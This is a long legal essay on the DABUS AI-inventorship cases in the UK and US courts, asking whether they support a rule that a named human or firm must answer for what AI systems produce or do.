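# The DABUS inventorship cases as a precedent for requiring an answerable person behind AI outputs

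## What DABUS was, and the argument built on its cases

DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", is an artificial intelligence system built and owned by Stephen Thaler, the founder and chief executive of Imagination Engines. From 2018 on, Thaler applied for patents on two inventions, a food container and a flashing light beacon, and told patent offices around the world that DABUS had invented both. Almost every office and court that ruled on the question held that an inventor must be a human being.

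Some readers take the DABUS rulings as support for a much wider rule, under which a named human or firm must answer for whatever an autonomous AI system produces or does. The cases were about a narrower and odder question than one would expect from the headlines, and whether they support the wider rule depends on what that question was.

### The machine and its two inventions

Most of what is known about how DABUS works comes from Thaler. In an interview with IPWatchdog, *AI Inventorship* (2023), he described a collection of many artificial neural networks, programs that learn patterns by adjusting the connections between simple units. When the system detects a new pattern in its surroundings, one network stores it as a memory. When it detects several features together, the networks that hold them link into a chain that represents an idea and its consequences. Some networks hold especially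 important memories, which Thaler calls "hot buttons". A simulated neurotransmitter strengthens any chain that reaches a hot button, while random disturbances gradually dissolve the others. A "witness" network monitors the chains and records the dominant ones, and a person can later query it with keywords, pictures or sounds.

On this account DABUS had no prompts and no particular goal, and Thaler calls it the sole creator of its ideas. When asked why the person who trained it should not count as an inventor, Thaler replied that parents and teachers also train human inventors, and nobody lists them on patent applications. Thaler also attributes feelings to DABUS, and a page from Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, presents "machine sentience" as one of the system's features. Whether or not DABUS was sentient, the patent applications depended only on the claim that it had come up with the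 inventions and that no human had.

The evidence for that claim is weak. Thaler described DABUS to IPWatchdog as "more of a proof-of-principle experiment conducted by just one person", and a reader commenting below the interview objected that a pattern absorbed from the environment is an input like any other. More importantly, the British authorities never investigated the claim. In *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)*, the UK Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Kitchin (2023) explained that the patent office could not question Thaler's factual assertions, so everyone assumed they were correct. The British case therefore settles what follows in law if a machine invents something by itself, but it is not evidence that one did.

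Thaler's account also has a weakness, because someone has to query the witness network and notice that an answer is worth patenting. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led the legal campaign, accepts that a person who recognises the relevance of an AI system's output may qualify as the inventor if picking it out takes inventive skill, though not if its importance is obvious (Abbott, 2019). In his view, someone who frames the problem inventively, or who designs a system to solve one specific problem, may also qualify. Thaler maintained that no one had contributed in any of these ways to the DABUS inventions.

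The inventions are modest. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, the campaign's record of its applications, reproduces both abstracts. The container's wall has a fractal profile, a shape whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each pit on one side of the wall forms a bulge on the other, so containers can lock together. The profile also improves grip and heat transfer. The beacon, which the abstract calls a "neural flame", flashes about four times a second in an irregular pattern meant to stand out against competing lights, for instance in an emergency.

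### What the campaign wanted

According to The Artificial Inventor Project's *Resources*, the project behind the test cases grew out of Abbott's scholarship at the University of Surrey, which argued that AI-generated output should be eligible for intellectual property rights and that applicants should say openly when an AI system produced it. Thaler provided the machine and the inventions, and an international group of lawyers, all working without pay according to the project's *Team*, handled the litigation.

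Thaler's team filed first in the United Kingdom, in October and November 2018, because the office there can examine whether an invention is new and non-obvious before it turns to formalities such as the inventor's name. Thaler waited until both applications had passed that check before filing the forms that named DABUS, in July 2019. The team then combined the two applications into one international application and took it to 18 jurisdictions.

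Abbott asked that the AI system be listed on the patent as the inventor and that its owner hold the patent. Opponents often attacked ownership by the machine, which the project never proposed. Abbott wrote that "an AI would not own a patent," because an AI system lacks legal and moral rights and so cannot own property. The argument for granting the patent was that the prospect of one may motivate the people who build and use the machine, though it won't motivate the machine itself. Abbott argued that naming the machine as the inventor was a matter of honesty. Since at least the 1980s, people had claimed to hold patents on AI-generated inventions, yet none had disclosed the AI system's role in the application, and some said their attorneys had advised them to list themselves as inventors. Abbott thought this unfair to human inventors, because it gives someone who merely asked a machine for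 an answer the same credit as someone who worked it out.

So the dispute was about credit and title. If Thaler had won everywhere, every patent would still have named a human, Thaler himself, as applicant and owner.

### Inventor, applicant and owner

That outcome is possible because different parties can fill the three roles in a patent. The inventor is the person who devised the invention. The applicant asks for the patent. The owner holds the patent once the office grants it, and can stop others from using the invention.

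If a chemist at a drug company discovers a new compound as part of the job, the chemist is the inventor. The company files the application, which makes it the applicant. It will also own the patent, because under the UK Patents Act 1977 an invention that an employee makes in the course of normal duties belongs to the employer if those duties might reasonably be expected to lead to an invention. The chemist keeps the right to be named on the patent as its inventor, and the company must file a statement that identifies the inventor and indicates how the right to the patent passed from the chemist to it. The requirement to identify the inventor is an example of a naming rule, which is a rule that a form, patent or publication must state the name of a person of a given kind.

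Such arrangements are routine, and businesses own most patents. Thaler's applications followed the same pattern, with DABUS in the chemist's place and Thaler in the company's. But Thaler did not and could not have an employment contract with DABUS, so he relied instead on accession, the old rule of property law that the farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. He argued that whoever owns a machine likewise owns what it invents. The UK Supreme Court rejected the analogy.

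### Persons, natural and legal

In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, including human beings and companies. The status of being a legal person is called legal personality. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of abilities: to own property, make contracts, owe obligations, and sue and be sued. The bundle varies, and a company has a different one from a human being.

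This explains how a company can own a patent without being an inventor. Ownership is a right that any legal person can hold, but inventing is something a human being does. Lord Kitchin relied on an earlier ruling of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that the inventor is the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. A company can obtain the patent only by tracing its claim back to that person. This is fairly intuitive, since anything a company's laboratory comes up with was thought of by somebody in the laboratory. The Artificial Inventor Project reports that Cyprus and Monaco are exceptions and allow a company to be the inventor. DABUS failed at an earlier point than a company would, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person.

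Legislators and courts grant legal personality, and they have not limited it to people and companies. The Law Commission mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the question of a new legal category for robots, but took it no further. The Commission reports the argument that personality for AI systems could fill gaps in liability, and the counterargument that developers could use such systems as "liability shields". None of the legal systems at issue here has granted AI systems personality, so an AI system cannot be sued or prosecuted.

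### What it means to answer for something

If the machine can't answer for its output, someone else has to, or nobody does. Answering can take several forms. One is giving an account, as when a public authority has to explain which factors it considered in refusing a visa. Another is correcting what went wrong, as when a court overturns a decision that the authority had no power to make. A third is paying, as when a company is successfully sued for negligence. The last is punishment, such as a conviction for fraud. An answerable party is a human or firm that the law or an institution can hold to at least one of these. They can apply separately or together to the same party. The Law Commission discusses lawyers who file court documents citing cases that an AI system made up. Such a lawyer is responsible for the document however it was written, has to correct it, and may face a negligence claim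 or proceedings for contempt of court.

The law offers three basic routes to compensation, of which fault is the most familiar. To win a claim in negligence, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. The Law Commission gives the example of a domestic robot that passes every test, goes on sale and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons no one can reconstruct. The harm was probably foreseeable, since the law doesn't require anyone to have predicted the exact mechanism. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty and owe nothing in negligence.

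Strict liability does not require fault. Under the product liability rules that European countries adopted from the 1980s, the producer of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the producer was careful, and in some cases the importer or supplier must pay instead. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another person committed. The standard example is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. It requires a second person who did wrong, which matters when software caused the harm.

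When an AI system causes harm and none of these routes makes a legal person liable, there is a liability gap. The Law Commission does not treat every such gap as a defect. Plenty of harm caused by humans also leads to no liability.

### The argument

People already connect the DABUS rulings with this second body of law, if loosely. Law360's *How Agentic AI Is Testing The Limits Of Patent Law* (2025) discusses the rulings together with AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions with little human direction, and warns that any reform must preserve the balance between rewarding innovation and "maintaining human accountability". That is some way short of a general rule. Spelled out in full, the argument for one would run like this:

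1. The law does not treat an AI system as a person.
2. So a human being must stand behind anything an AI system invents.
3. The reason for step 2 applies equally to everything else an AI system produces or does.
4. So every output of an AI agent needs a named human or firm to answer for it.

The argument has an obvious appeal. Elisabeth Laing, one of the judges in the English Court of Appeal, stated its first step in a line quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *AI can’t be granted patent, UK court rules* (2021): "Only a person can have rights. A machine cannot". Lawyers who work on AI harms begin from the same place. According to the law firm Freshfields, a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how English private law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on someone who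 has. Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the taskforce's page for that statement, lists Jacob Turner among the drafters and Abbott in the expert group. Both had represented Thaler in the Supreme Court.

However, step 2 requires a human being, while step 4 allows a firm. "Stand behind" could mean having devised the output, having signed a form about it, or having to pay when it goes wrong. DABUS was also not an AI agent in the current sense, because it produced ideas for a container and a lamp rather than taking actions such as booking flights or sending emails.

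The British and American rulings on DABUS bear on steps 1 and 2, and American law also shows what a named inventor has to do. The German, Swiss and South African cases bear on step 2, because Germany and Switzerland found a human to name and South Africa granted a patent that names the machine. Scientific journals' refusal to list AI systems as authors bears on step 3. Air Canada's attempt to disown what its chatbot told a customer bears on steps 3 and 4, as does California's law on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. English negligence law bears on steps 1 and 3, since it applies the same premise outside patent law. European product liability law and Britain's law on self-driving cars bear on step 4, because they designate a firm before anything goes wrong. So do the incidents where AI agents attacked outside computer systems and people had to work out afterwards who would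 answer for it.

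## The United Kingdom: no machine inventor, and no late change of name

Thaler lost his British case four times in four years. In December 2019, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office refused to let the two applications proceed. The High Court upheld that decision in 2020, as did the Court of Appeal by two judges to one in 2021 and the Supreme Court unanimously in December 2023. Lord Justice Birss, who dissented in *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), thought both sides had misjudged what the case was about. He called it an "object lesson in the risks of advocacy being distracted by glamour", because most of it concerned how a patent office should process a form.

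The form is the interesting part for the wider argument about AI and accountability. British law requires a human inventor, which seems at first to support the first two steps of that argument. But the courts also had to explain why the law requires an inventor's name and what happens when there is no inventor to name.

### Two sections of the Patents Act

The dispute concerned sections 7 and 13 of the Patents Act 1977. Under section 7 anyone may apply for a patent, but the office may grant one only to the people the section lists "and to no other person". The patent goes "primarily" to the inventor. Someone else takes priority if a rule of law or an earlier agreement gave them the rights in the invention from the moment it was made, as happens with many employers. Anyone who later acquires those rights, for instance by buying them, can also obtain the patent. The Act defines the inventor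 as the "actual deviser" of the invention. The applicant is presumed to be entitled to the patent unless someone shows otherwise.

Section 13 requires applicants to name whoever they believe to be the inventor and, if that is someone else, to indicate how they came to have the right to the patent. They do this on Form 7. An application without a proper statement counts as withdrawn once the deadline passes, which for Thaler's first two applications was sixteen months after filing.

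Thaler wrote "DABUS" in the box for the inventor's family name, and in the box about his right to the patent he wrote that he owned the machine. When the office objected, he filed amended forms stating that he identified no person as the inventor, because DABUS alone had conceived the invention. According to Managing IP's *In-house intrigue over UK AI-inventor guidelines*, the office also told its examiners, in a sentence added to its formalities manual, not to accept an "AI inventor", since that does not identify a person.

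### Why the inventor has to be human

Thaler's lawyers argued that the phrase "actual deviser" does not mention persons, and that the drafters of the Act had plainly assumed inventors would be human but had not required it. Nobody claimed that DABUS was a person. Every judge who considered the lawyers' argument, including Birss, rejected it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin held that sections 7 and 13 can only be read as requiring an inventor to be a natural person.

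Most of the reasoning concerns who can hold rights. The office may grant the patent to the inventor, so the inventor must be capable of receiving one. The inventor also has a right to be mentioned, so must be capable of having rights. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Arnold classed this as a moral right, like an author's right to credit, and only persons have moral rights. Other provisions also imply that the inventor is a person. For example, if someone leaks an invention in breach of the inventor's confidence during the six months before filing, the leak does not spoil the application, which implies that the inventor can confide in people.

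This establishes that an inventor must be a person, but not that the person must be a human being, since companies hold rights too. To reach that further conclusion, Lord Kitchin relied on the ordinary meaning of "deviser" and on Lord Hoffmann's ruling in the House of Lords that the inventor is a natural person. That ruling came in *Yeda*, an earlier dispute over who was entitled to a patent.

Birss looked into the history of the phrase "actual deviser", which neither side had mentioned. Under the Statute of Monopolies of 1623, patents went to the "true and first inventor", which included people who had merely imported an invention into the country. As far as Birss knew, Parliament first used "actual deviser" in the Patents Act 1949, to distinguish the person who really had the idea from importers and the like. So the word "actual" served to exclude humans who hadn't done the inventing. Lady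 Justice Elisabeth Laing thought it clear that Parliament did not have thinking machines in mind when it passed the Patents Act 1977 either, and that it would have to amend that Act before anyone could patent what such machines invent. Lord Kitchin quoted this with approval.

In the High Court in 2020, Marcus Smith had offered another reason for the rule. A patentable invention must involve an "inventive step", meaning that it would not be obvious to a skilled person, and he thought this suggested something arising from a human mind. Birss disagreed because the test is objective. It depends on what an imaginary skilled person would find obvious, and many real inventors think their own inventions were obvious. A machine's product could also pass the test. Arnold agreed that the inventive step did not independently support the rule.

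The British courts rejected DABUS as an inventor because it could not hold the rights that the Act gives to inventors. They assumed that DABUS had come up with something new, so the decision did not depend on whether machines can do that. They also did not say that someone must take responsibility for whatever a machine comes up with.

### Claiming through the inventor

The UK Supreme Court adopted Lord Hoffmann's account of how the Act connects patent owners with inventors. A patent may go only to the inventor or to someone claiming through the inventor. An employer claims through the employee, and a company that buys the rights claims through the seller, and so ultimately through the inventor. In a dispute over entitlement, a court must therefore decide who the inventor was before it can ask whether someone else should have the patent.

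Thaler said he was not the inventor, and he had no inventor to claim through. DABUS could not be an inventor in law and, without legal personality, could not assign rights or agree to work for anybody. Thaler had at first described himself as DABUS's "assignee", meaning that it had transferred its rights to him, but he dropped that claim. On the facts he put forward, the inventions had no inventor in law, and section 7 gave nobody the right to patent them.

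The Supreme Court's decision is awkward for anyone who wants to build a general rule on it. The second step of the wider argument was that a human being must stand behind anything an AI system invents. The court decided that if no human being devised something, nobody can patent it. It did not treat the human most closely involved as the inventor.

A reader commenting on *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, argued that the court had left "a bit of a mess". If a machine cannot be an inventor, the reader wrote, then someone else must have been, perhaps the machine's creator, its operator or the person who interpreted its output, depending on the facts. That inference would have made the case a much stronger precedent for requiring an answerable person behind AI outputs. But the justices could hardly draw it, because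 they had to assume that DABUS had worked alone.

Refusing the patent when there is no inventor is also fairly easy to accept, because the applicant goes without a monopoly and other people may use the idea. If a court refused an injury claim because there was no answerable person, the victim would go without compensation.

### The cow and the calf

Thaler argued that, even without a human inventor, he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. Section 7 allows a patent to be granted to someone who, under a rule of law, had the rights in the invention from the start. Thaler relied on the rule of accession, under which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. He added that he had designed DABUS to produce inventions, so these were its expected fruits, and that he had been the first to possess them.

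Arnold gave this argument its fullest answer in the Court of Appeal. He went back to the account of accession in William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, which took the doctrine from Roman law. Blackstone's examples, which include growing vegetables, pregnant animals and embroidered cloth, are all physical things. Someone who has exclusive control of a cow can generally control its calf as well. But an invention is information, which any number of people can use at once, so having the machine does not give its owner exclusive possession of the invention.

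English law also does not recognise property in information, even secret information. Arnold illustrated this with an Australian case about a grower who had bred a commercially successful nectarine. A trespasser stole four twigs from the orchard and grew trees from them. The grower won because the trespasser had taken a trade secret, the genetic information in the wood, but the court did not treat that information as the grower's property.

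Abbott, who argued this part of the appeal, admitted that he could find no case in which accession had given anyone an intangible thing, and that it sometimes clearly would not. If you take a photograph with a friend's camera, your friend does not own the copyright. The owner of a mobile phone does not own all the data it transmits. During the hearing, Birss suggested the legend of St Columba as a possible precedent. Columba copied an abbot's psalter without permission, and the king ruled for the abbot, saying "to every cow her calf", and so to every book its copy. Arnold replied that this was only an analogy, and a poor one, since the abbot would have had copyright as the author of the text whether or not he owned the parchment.

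Lord Kitchin, writing for the UK Supreme Court, rejected the accession argument because it assumed that DABUS could be an inventor and treated an invention as tangible property. Accession concerns new physical things that come from existing ones. DABUS had produced concepts for devices and descriptions of how to put them into practice, and he saw no principled basis for extending the doctrine to such concepts and descriptions.

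Birss was more open to the machine's owner having some claim. He imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads DABUS's description of the invention and applies for a patent, falsely claiming to be the inventor. The patent office would grant it. Thaler could sue the burglar for breach of confidence, and Birss thought it would be odd if a court upheld that claim but could not also find that Thaler had a better right to the patent than the burglar. He saw no insurmountable barrier to a new rule in favour of the machine's owner, though he did not need to decide. But the example only compares Thaler with a thief, so it does not show that Thaler has a right to a patent when nobody else is claiming one.

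If the accession argument had succeeded, owning a machine would have been enough to connect a person with everything it produced. One could then have asked whether an owner who takes the benefits should also pay for any harm the machine causes. The courts' rejection of the argument doesn't settle that question, because they relied on the nature of information and on Parliament's closed list of people who may be granted a patent, and neither bears on liability for harm.

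### The dissent

Birss agreed that DABUS was not an inventor but disagreed with his colleagues about what an applicant must tell the office. Section 13 requires the applicant to identify the person whom he *believes* to be the inventor, and Thaler honestly believed that there was none. Birss wrote in the Court of Appeal that all inventors are people, but "it does not follow that all inventions have a person who invented them". In his view, Thaler had complied with section 13, and the office could grant the patent without naming an inventor.

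He supported this with the Banks Committee's 1970 report on the British patent system. Applicants then had to name the true and first inventor, and someone who had acquired the rights also had to file the inventor's written assent. Employers complained that they could not always work out whose assent they needed, and an honest mistake could apparently put the patent at risk. The committee also recognised that the office could not check these declarations. It recommended that applicants should have to name only the person they believed to be the inventor, and that honest errors should not invalidate a patent.

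Birss concluded that section 13 exists to put information on the public record. When the office grants a patent, it does not endorse the applicant's claim to it. Anyone with a better claim can see the record and come forward. Birss admitted that Thaler's claim might never be tested, since only a rival could challenge it and there might not be one. But he thought Parliament had deliberately accepted that result. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys made similar submissions to the Supreme Court.

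The other two judges accepted much of the history and agreed that it is not the office's job to investigate whether an applicant's statements are true. They disagreed with their colleague about what follows when a statement is legally inadequate even if taken as true. Elisabeth Laing distinguished an applicant who does not know who the inventor was from one who asserts that the inventor was not a person. Thaler had done the second, which made it plain that section 7 could not apply to him. Arnold called Thaler's answer a "legal impossibility". The office could reject it without investigating the facts, because it was taking Thaler at his word.

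The Supreme Court agreed with the majority. It relied on *Nippon Piston Ring*, a case from the 1980s in which a company lost its applications because it had never indicated how it had acquired the right to the patents. The office may likewise object if applicant C relies on a transfer from A to B. Lord Kitchin concluded from such cases that the office can step in when a statement is "obviously defective or insufficient". Thaler's mistake was one of law rather than fact. He was never in doubt about how the inventions had come about, but he wrongly relied on the proposition that a machine can be an inventor and its owner can take the patent.

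The majority's view seems stronger. Birss's reading would require the office to grant a patent to an applicant whose own form shows that he is not on the list of people who may have one. But Birss identified a real problem when he observed that if Thaler had written his own name on the form, the office would have accepted it and the patents would have gone ahead.

### How little the Supreme Court decided

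In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Kitchin confined himself to what the 1977 Act meant and how it applied to Thaler's applications. He said the court was not deciding whether inventions made autonomously by AI systems should be patentable, or whether the law should expand the meaning of "inventor" to include machines. Those are policy questions about the purpose of patents and the incentives they create, and he thought that rapid progress in AI might have made them more important. He also thought that Thaler's lack of success in other countries did not help the patent office, because the outcome depended on the British statute.

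The ruling was also narrow on its facts, since the courts assumed Thaler's account of DABUS was correct without investigating it. Lord Kitchin stressed that Thaler had never claimed, in Britain, to be an inventor who had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. If he had, the result "might well have been different".

That remark matters a great deal in practice because most people who use AI in research could describe it as a tool. The barrister Jane Lambert read the remark, in *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS*, as a hint that the owner of a machine might qualify as the inventor. She compared this with drug companies analysing huge datasets to find new uses for known medicines. She expected Parliament to decide whether to change the law, possibly after an international agreement.

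A later court would therefore find it hard to draw a general principle about AI from the judgment. It interprets a definition in one Act, on facts that everybody assumed, and it doesn't discuss who should answer for harm.

### What the inventor's name is for

The judges treated the naming of a human inventor as a way to give the inventor credit and to help other people decide whether to dispute the applicant's claim, rather than as a way to hold someone to account. Lord Kitchin explained in the UK Supreme Court that the information allows the patent office to consider whether an application is genuine, and allows a third party to decide whether to object. For instance, a researcher who finds that a former colleague has applied for a patent on a joint project can look up who is named as the inventor.

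*Section 13* of the Manual of Patent Practice, the patent office's own guide, similarly describes the statutory section as giving inventors a right to be mentioned, requiring applicants to identify them, and allowing anyone to object to a person named as an inventor. An applicant who fails to file a proper statement loses the application.

The standard is deliberately low. Applicants have to say who they believe the inventor is and indicate, but not prove, how they acquired the right to the patent. Lord Kitchin's reason was that the office lacks the resources to investigate every claim. The rule is also meant to keep honest applicants from losing a patent because they misjudged which member of a team had the crucial idea.

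Under the Patents Rules 2007, an inventor may apply before publication to waive the right to have their name and address mentioned, provided that they give reasons and the office accepts them. This option makes much more sense if the mention is meant to benefit the inventor than if it is meant to show injured people whom to sue.

Neither section 7 nor section 13 makes the inventor liable for harm. If Thaler's beacon distracted a driver and caused a crash, nobody would have to pay damages merely because they were named as its inventor. The victim would have to rely on another branch of law, such as negligence, and the defendant could be the inventor or a manufacturer who had never met the inventor.

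The applicant is the closest thing to an answerable party in the patent system. Only a person can apply, and Thaler never disputed that. He was the applicant throughout, dealt with the office's objections, and bore the consequences when the applications failed. Even the patent that Birss would have granted, with no inventor named, would have had an identifiable applicant. But that applicant could have been a company, and the patent would have had one whether or not the inventor had to be human.

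### Thaler names himself

On 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new Form 7, this time naming himself as the inventor.

The form belonged to another of Thaler's applications, a divisional application filed in May 2022. An applicant splits a divisional application off from an earlier one to keep the earlier filing date. The original form had identified no person as the inventor. The new form named one, but Thaler sent other documents with it. The amended first page of the application stated that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously. An addendum said that Thaler had built, trained and used DABUS but was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". It added that DABUS had received only general training and had itself recognised what was new and important in its output.

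A hearing officer, Andrew Bushell, rejected the form in August 2024. He thought the file showed that Thaler had never believed himself to be the inventor. Thaler appealed to the High Court, where Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy judge, dismissed the appeal in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025).

Thaler explained the change by saying that he now understood the law differently, though his view of the facts was the same. Tappin found this hard to follow, because the Supreme Court had confirmed what every earlier tribunal had said about machines without changing what makes a human being an inventor. Still, he accepted that Thaler's belief might have changed, even if the reason was illogical. He therefore set aside the earlier forms and considered only what Thaler had filed on 22 December.

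Abbott argued that Thaler could reasonably call himself the inventor, because no British court had decided how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention. It might be enough to have designed, trained or owned the system, to have caused it to produce the invention, or to have been the first person to appreciate the result. He pointed to American guidance, and to German and Swiss rulings that found ways to accept Thaler as the inventor. Tappin called these materials interesting but noted that they came from different legislative schemes. He declined to decide what contribution is sufficient, so the question remains open in Britain.

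He did decide that a human name can be "obviously defective". Suppose an applicant lists themselves and a Dr X as inventors, but then writes that Dr X devised the invention and that the applicant is Dr X's employer. The office can see without investigating, from the applicant's own statement, that the applicant is not an inventor. Thaler's filing had the same flaw, because it credited him on the form but credited DABUS with everything in the attached papers.

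The divisional application was also filed too late. An applicant cannot split an application off from one that has lapsed, and Tappin held that the earlier application had lapsed in June 2021, when the deadline for a valid statement of inventorship passed. Thaler argued that it lapsed only when the office ruled on the point in May 2022. Tappin observed that, if this were right, applicants could extend their own deadlines by demanding a hearing. Thaler also invoked the human right to peaceful enjoyment of one's possessions, since a patent application is a kind of property. Tappin replied that this property had always been conditional on its owner complying with the rules.

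Thaler then changed lawyers and asked for permission to appeal. Tappin refused on 21 November 2025 in a second High Court judgment, also named *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). He described the grounds of appeal as "lengthy and in places incoherent or misconceived". Among other things, Thaler argued that the office should have looked only at the form and ignored the addendum, but he had not raised this before and gave no legal basis for it.

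In another ground, Thaler's new lawyers argued that whatever a computer program invents is the invention of the person who devised the program. They added that "the rule of law that a master is responsible" meant that Thaler was entitled to apply. This looks like an appeal to vicarious liability. It reasons from an owner's supposed responsibility for a machine to a right to a patent, whereas the wider argument about AI reasons from inventorship to responsibility. Tappin did not discuss the rule, but he saw no real prospect of success in the ground as a whole and could not recall anyone arguing it before him.

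Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal. Lambert (2025), in *The End of DABUS?*, suggested that this might not be "an entirely forlorn cause" because of the strength of Birss's dissent there in 2021. His chances look slim, because the Supreme Court has since rejected the part of the dissent that would have helped him. There is no known ruling from the Court of Appeal on any further attempt.

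### The name that nobody checks

During the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked the patent office's barrister, Stuart Baran, whether the office would have objected if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. Baran answered that nothing would have happened. He said the office does not check whether the named person or a colleague made the invention, or even whether the named person exists: "We don't check the electoral roll." The High Court reproduced the exchange in its September 2025 judgment.

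Thaler complained that he was being treated worse than other applicants because he had been open about the role of AI. Tappin accepted that an applicant who had claimed to be the inventor and kept quiet about the AI system would no doubt have met no objection. He suggested that a rule requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said that this was not a matter for him. He could not overlook the defect merely because Thaler had volunteered the information that revealed it.

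An IPKat post called Thaler a victim of his own honesty and said it was certain that other people are filing applications in human names for inventions that AI systems created. The post gives no figures, which would be hard to collect because such applications look like any others. The claim is consistent with Abbott's report that some applicants had concealed an AI system's role on their attorneys' advice.

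Two applicants could own identical machines, seek patents for identical inventions and both write their own names on Form 7. If one also attached an honest account of how the machine did the work, that applicant would lose the application, while the other would get past the formalities. The office therefore applies the human-inventor rule according to what applicants disclose, so a name on a British patent is not much evidence that the person devised the invention.

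In ordinary cases this may not matter much, because the patent system relies on rivals to do the checking. A scientist whose employer has credited the wrong person has a good reason to complain. But if a machine did the inventing, as Thaler said DABUS had, there is no overlooked scientist to complain. Anyone may apply to have a wrongly named inventor removed, but that doesn't cancel the patent. Only a person with a better right to the patent can have it revoked on the ground that the owner was not entitled to it, and usually only within two years. Baran accepted in the Court of Appeal that if Thaler had falsely claimed to be the inventor, the patents would probably have stood, since it was hard to imagine who could challenge them.

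A law requiring a human name on everything an AI agent produces would have the same problem if officials handled it the same way. People could easily comply, and they would have a reason to supply a name and say as little as possible about what the machine did. To make the named person answerable, the law would have to attach duties to the name, and somebody would need both the power and a reason to check that name.

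There would also have to be consequences for lying, and British patent law is unclear about them. Arnold expressly left open what should happen to an applicant who lies about the inventor's identity, because nobody had suggested that Thaler had done so. Birss noted that American patent law allows arguments about fraud on the patent office, and said that he would not welcome them in Britain.

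## The United States: a human who conceives, signs and can lose the patent

Naming an inventor has more legal consequences in the United States than in Britain. The inventor there normally has to sign a declaration, and lying in it deliberately is a crime. A company accused of infringing the patent can also challenge it for naming the wrong people. The United States therefore comes closer than Britain to making somebody answer for an invention, although what that person answers for is fairly narrow.

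### The word "individual"

Thaler applied for American patents on the container and the beacon in July 2019, naming DABUS as the sole inventor. In place of the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. Because inventors must submit a sworn statement, he filed one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document supposedly transferring DABUS's rights to him. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treated the applications as incomplete because they named no valid inventor. A federal court in Virginia agreed, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, upheld that decision in August 2022.

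In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit only had to decide what "individual" means in the Patent Act. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, or the individuals collectively if they did it jointly. Judge Stark wrote that the court did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", meaning the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

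The Act does not define "individual". The judges relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, a 2012 case in which the US Supreme Court held that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise. People ordinarily use the word this way too. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for federal statutes, also supports this reading. It defines "person" to include corporations, partnerships and other entities "as well as individuals", which implies that individuals are distinct from corporations.

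Nothing in the Patent Act suggested that Congress meant anything unusual. The Act refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". It also requires inventors to state that they believe they made the invention. The court did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but it saw no evidence that one can. It also noted that Thaler had submitted DABUS's statement himself.

The American courts needed fewer steps than the British courts to conclude that an inventor must be human, because the American definition excludes both companies and machines. The Federal Circuit had held in earlier cases that neither corporations nor sovereign states can be inventors.

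Thaler replied that under the Act "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent, and that "whoever" elsewhere in the Act includes companies, since companies can infringe patents. The Federal Circuit answered that the ability of non-humans to infringe a patent has no bearing on whether they can be inventors. This matters directly to the wider argument about AI and accountability because, under the same statute, a company can be liable for infringement but can never be an inventor. Congress treated the two questions separately and used different words for them.

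As in Britain, the court took Thaler's account of DABUS as given, because the patent office had not challenged it. Thaler argued that such patents would encourage innovation, which the judges called speculative. They also noted that the case did not concern inventions that humans make with the help of AI, and left open whether those are patentable. The US Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2024) described patent applicants as "left in limbo" after the ruling. This is understandable, because most people who use AI in research would say that it assisted them.

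### Conception

To decide who invented something, American courts ask who conceived it. The Federal Circuit defines conception as forming in one's own mind a "definite and permanent idea" of the whole invention in working form. The inventor must have a particular solution to the problem, "not just a general goal or research plan". The idea is definite enough once someone with ordinary skill in the field could make it work, which lawyers call reduction to practice, without extensive research or experiment. If an engineer works out a new hinge on paper, down to the shape of each part, and a machinist cuts the first one to the drawing, only the engineer has conceived it.

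The inventor is the person who forms the complete idea, and that person may get help. In *O'Reilly v. Morse*, a nineteenth-century case about the telegraph, the Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether Samuel Morse got his information from books or from talking with experts.

Thaler told the patent office that he had contributed nothing to the conception of the container or the beacon, and that any skilled person could have put DABUS's output into practice. If both statements are true, each idea was complete before any human knew of it, and Thaler would not qualify as the inventor even if he had named himself on the form.

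### From "significant contribution" to tool

The US patent office first tried to fill the gap with its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), which took effect on 13 February of that year. According to WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), using AI did not disqualify anyone, but a human had to make a "significant contribution" to the invention. Each of a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers, needed at least one human inventor.

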